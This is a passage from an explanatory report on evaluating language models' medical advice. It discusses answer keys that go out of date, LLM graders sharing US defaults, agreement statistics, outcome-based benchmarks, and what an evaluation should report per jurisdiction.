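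The criterion was hard to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised this to 0.40, still the lowest of any criterion. One of the paper's examples helps explain the difficulty. When asked for the easiest way to make the most money, a model suggested Craigslist and DoorDash, which are American companies but not American rules.

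GPT-5.4 mini graded the full set. In a check of 31 examples, its grades on this criterion matched the human labels 83% of the time. That 17% error rate is higher than most of the failure rates in the table, so the large differences, such as the one between Claude with and without search, are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Keys that go out of date

Johnson and Gaissmaier reused their May 2025 answer key in 2026. If the Task Force changed a recommendation in between, a model that gave the new one would lose a mark. A panel's criteria can go out of date in the same way. A doctor who wrote a criterion in May 2025 saying that a low-risk American with a blood pressure of 134/84 should avoid drugs was following the guideline then in force. Three months later, a model would have been penalised under that criterion for giving current advice.

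An outdated answer key limits how high an up-to-date model can score. If the issuing body has changed 10% of the answers, a fully up-to-date model can score at most 90%, while one that has memorised the old edition can score 100%. The limit can be much lower, as in MedGUIDE, where fewer than half of the answers to the lung cancer questions are still correct.

Evaluators have good reason to freeze an answer key, because scores from different years are comparable only if the questions and answers stay the same. GPT-4.1 matched about 60% of recommendations in both of Johnson and Gaissmaier's rounds, which suggests that the newer models' higher scores reflect real changes in the models. An evaluator can keep scores comparable and also measure agreement with current standards by reporting one score on the frozen key and another on a current one.

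It also helps to keep the old answer and its dates in the answer key. TempoMed-Bench does this by including the outdated recommendation as an option, so the results distinguish a model that gives an outdated answer from one that is wrong in some other way.

### Graders that share the model's default

Language models graded the replies in the Task Force study, HealthBench and WildSEEK. If the grader and the model under test both default to US standards, the grader may accept American answers that a local expert would reject.

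The danger is greatest when the grader has no written reference answer. In the example with two keys, suppose a grader must judge each reply from its own knowledge and also relies on the American rule. It would pass 27 of the 30 foreign answers that are wrong, and the model's score abroad would be 90% instead of 63%. HealthBench requires this kind of judgement in its criterion that a reply must contain no factual errors.

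A specific reference answer reduces the risk. Dixit and Hosseini found that models agreed well on whether a reply met a given criterion (kappa of 0.74–0.88) but barely agreed on which criteria were badly written (0.08–0.30). Models seem to grade consistently when told exactly what to look for. This agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, since graders with the same default would also agree.

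Agreement with doctors doesn't prove that a model is accurate. GPT-4.1 agreed with HealthBench's doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors had judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66% of them. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere between 66% and 100%, because nobody has established the correct verdict in the other cases.

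Graders can also penalise good local answers. Hisada and colleagues translated HealthBench's conversations into Japanese but had GPT-4.1 grade the replies against the English criteria. GPT-4.1's own instruction-following score fell from 0.631 to 0.395, while its accuracy score fell only from 0.604 to 0.536. The researchers think the grader applied the criteria too literally and marked down suitable Japanese replies. The model may also follow instructions less well in Japanese. Japanese doctors didn't grade the same replies, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

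Labels from people who know the local rules are the best check. Wang and Suresh relied on them to identify which country's rules each answer used. A larger study could have local experts label a sample, especially cases where countries differ, and report how often the automated grader disagreed with them.

### Whether patient outcomes should be the standard

Kaul and Khurshid object to using guidelines as the answer key at all. They argue that medicine exists to improve patients' outcomes, so evaluators should test whether a model can predict the results of treatment. Guidelines simplify, go out of date and can't cover every combination of illnesses.

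The main example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and she was taking a diuretic to treat it. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, cut the diuretic and successfully treated both problems. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other authoritative sources, recommended a higher dose of the diuretic. An evaluator whose reference answer followed the guidelines might have marked that recommendation correct.

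Doctors often depart from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which care followed guidelines only 55–60% of the time. In a study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 cases, and only 50.5% of the plans fully adhered to *BMJ Best Practice*. Some departures are mistakes, but an answer key based on guidelines also counts as errors the departures that fit the patient better than the guideline does.

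Tests based on outcomes are rare. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, Kaul and Khurshid found 16 reusable benchmarks that concerned treatment and used real outcomes.

The main reply is that outcomes take years to appear and are hard to attribute to the advice. The 45-year-old described earlier has a 3% chance of heart disease or stroke over ten years. If tablets would cut that to 2.4%, a trial would need roughly 11,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to detect the difference reliably. The 2017 American guideline lasted less than eight years, so it would have been replaced before such a trial finished. If one patient has a stroke, nobody can say whether different advice would have prevented it.

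In a trial that Bergamaschi and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned primary care sites to use an AI system or not. The system improved the quality of treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. The better plans may have made no difference to patients, which would support Kaul and Khurshid, or many patients may have been going to recover anyway and two weeks was too short to see a benefit.

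Kaul and Khurshid suggest partly solving the problem of delay by having models predict the results of trials that have already finished. Evaluators would then need trials that the models hadn't read about in training. Kaul and Khurshid also accept that trials have flaws and that the change would take years.

Outcomes and other evidence can't settle what the law requires or how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. An evaluator needs to say whether a test is about which treatment works best, for which outcomes are a good standard, or about what doctors in England recommend, for which guidelines are the right one.

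### What a sound evaluation states

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a score, with the 134/84 question as the example. The scores come from the earlier example with two answer keys, where England is the second country.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuing body | NICE for England; AHA and ACC for the United States |
| Jurisdiction | England or the United States if the question names it; otherwise "not stated" |
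| Edition date | NICE guideline as updated in February 2026; American guideline of August 2025 |
| Accepted alternatives | If the question names no country: either rule with its country, both rules with labels, or a question about where the user lives |
| Scores by jurisdiction | United States 90%, England 63%; on the 30 cases that differ, 90% and 0% |

Listing accepted alternatives takes the most work, because the evaluator has to decide before the test which other answers are correct. Evaluators who add alternatives only after reading the replies may be more generous to a model they like.

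Evaluators should report the number of cases on which the jurisdictions differ along with the scores. With 30 such cases, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 cases for each country.
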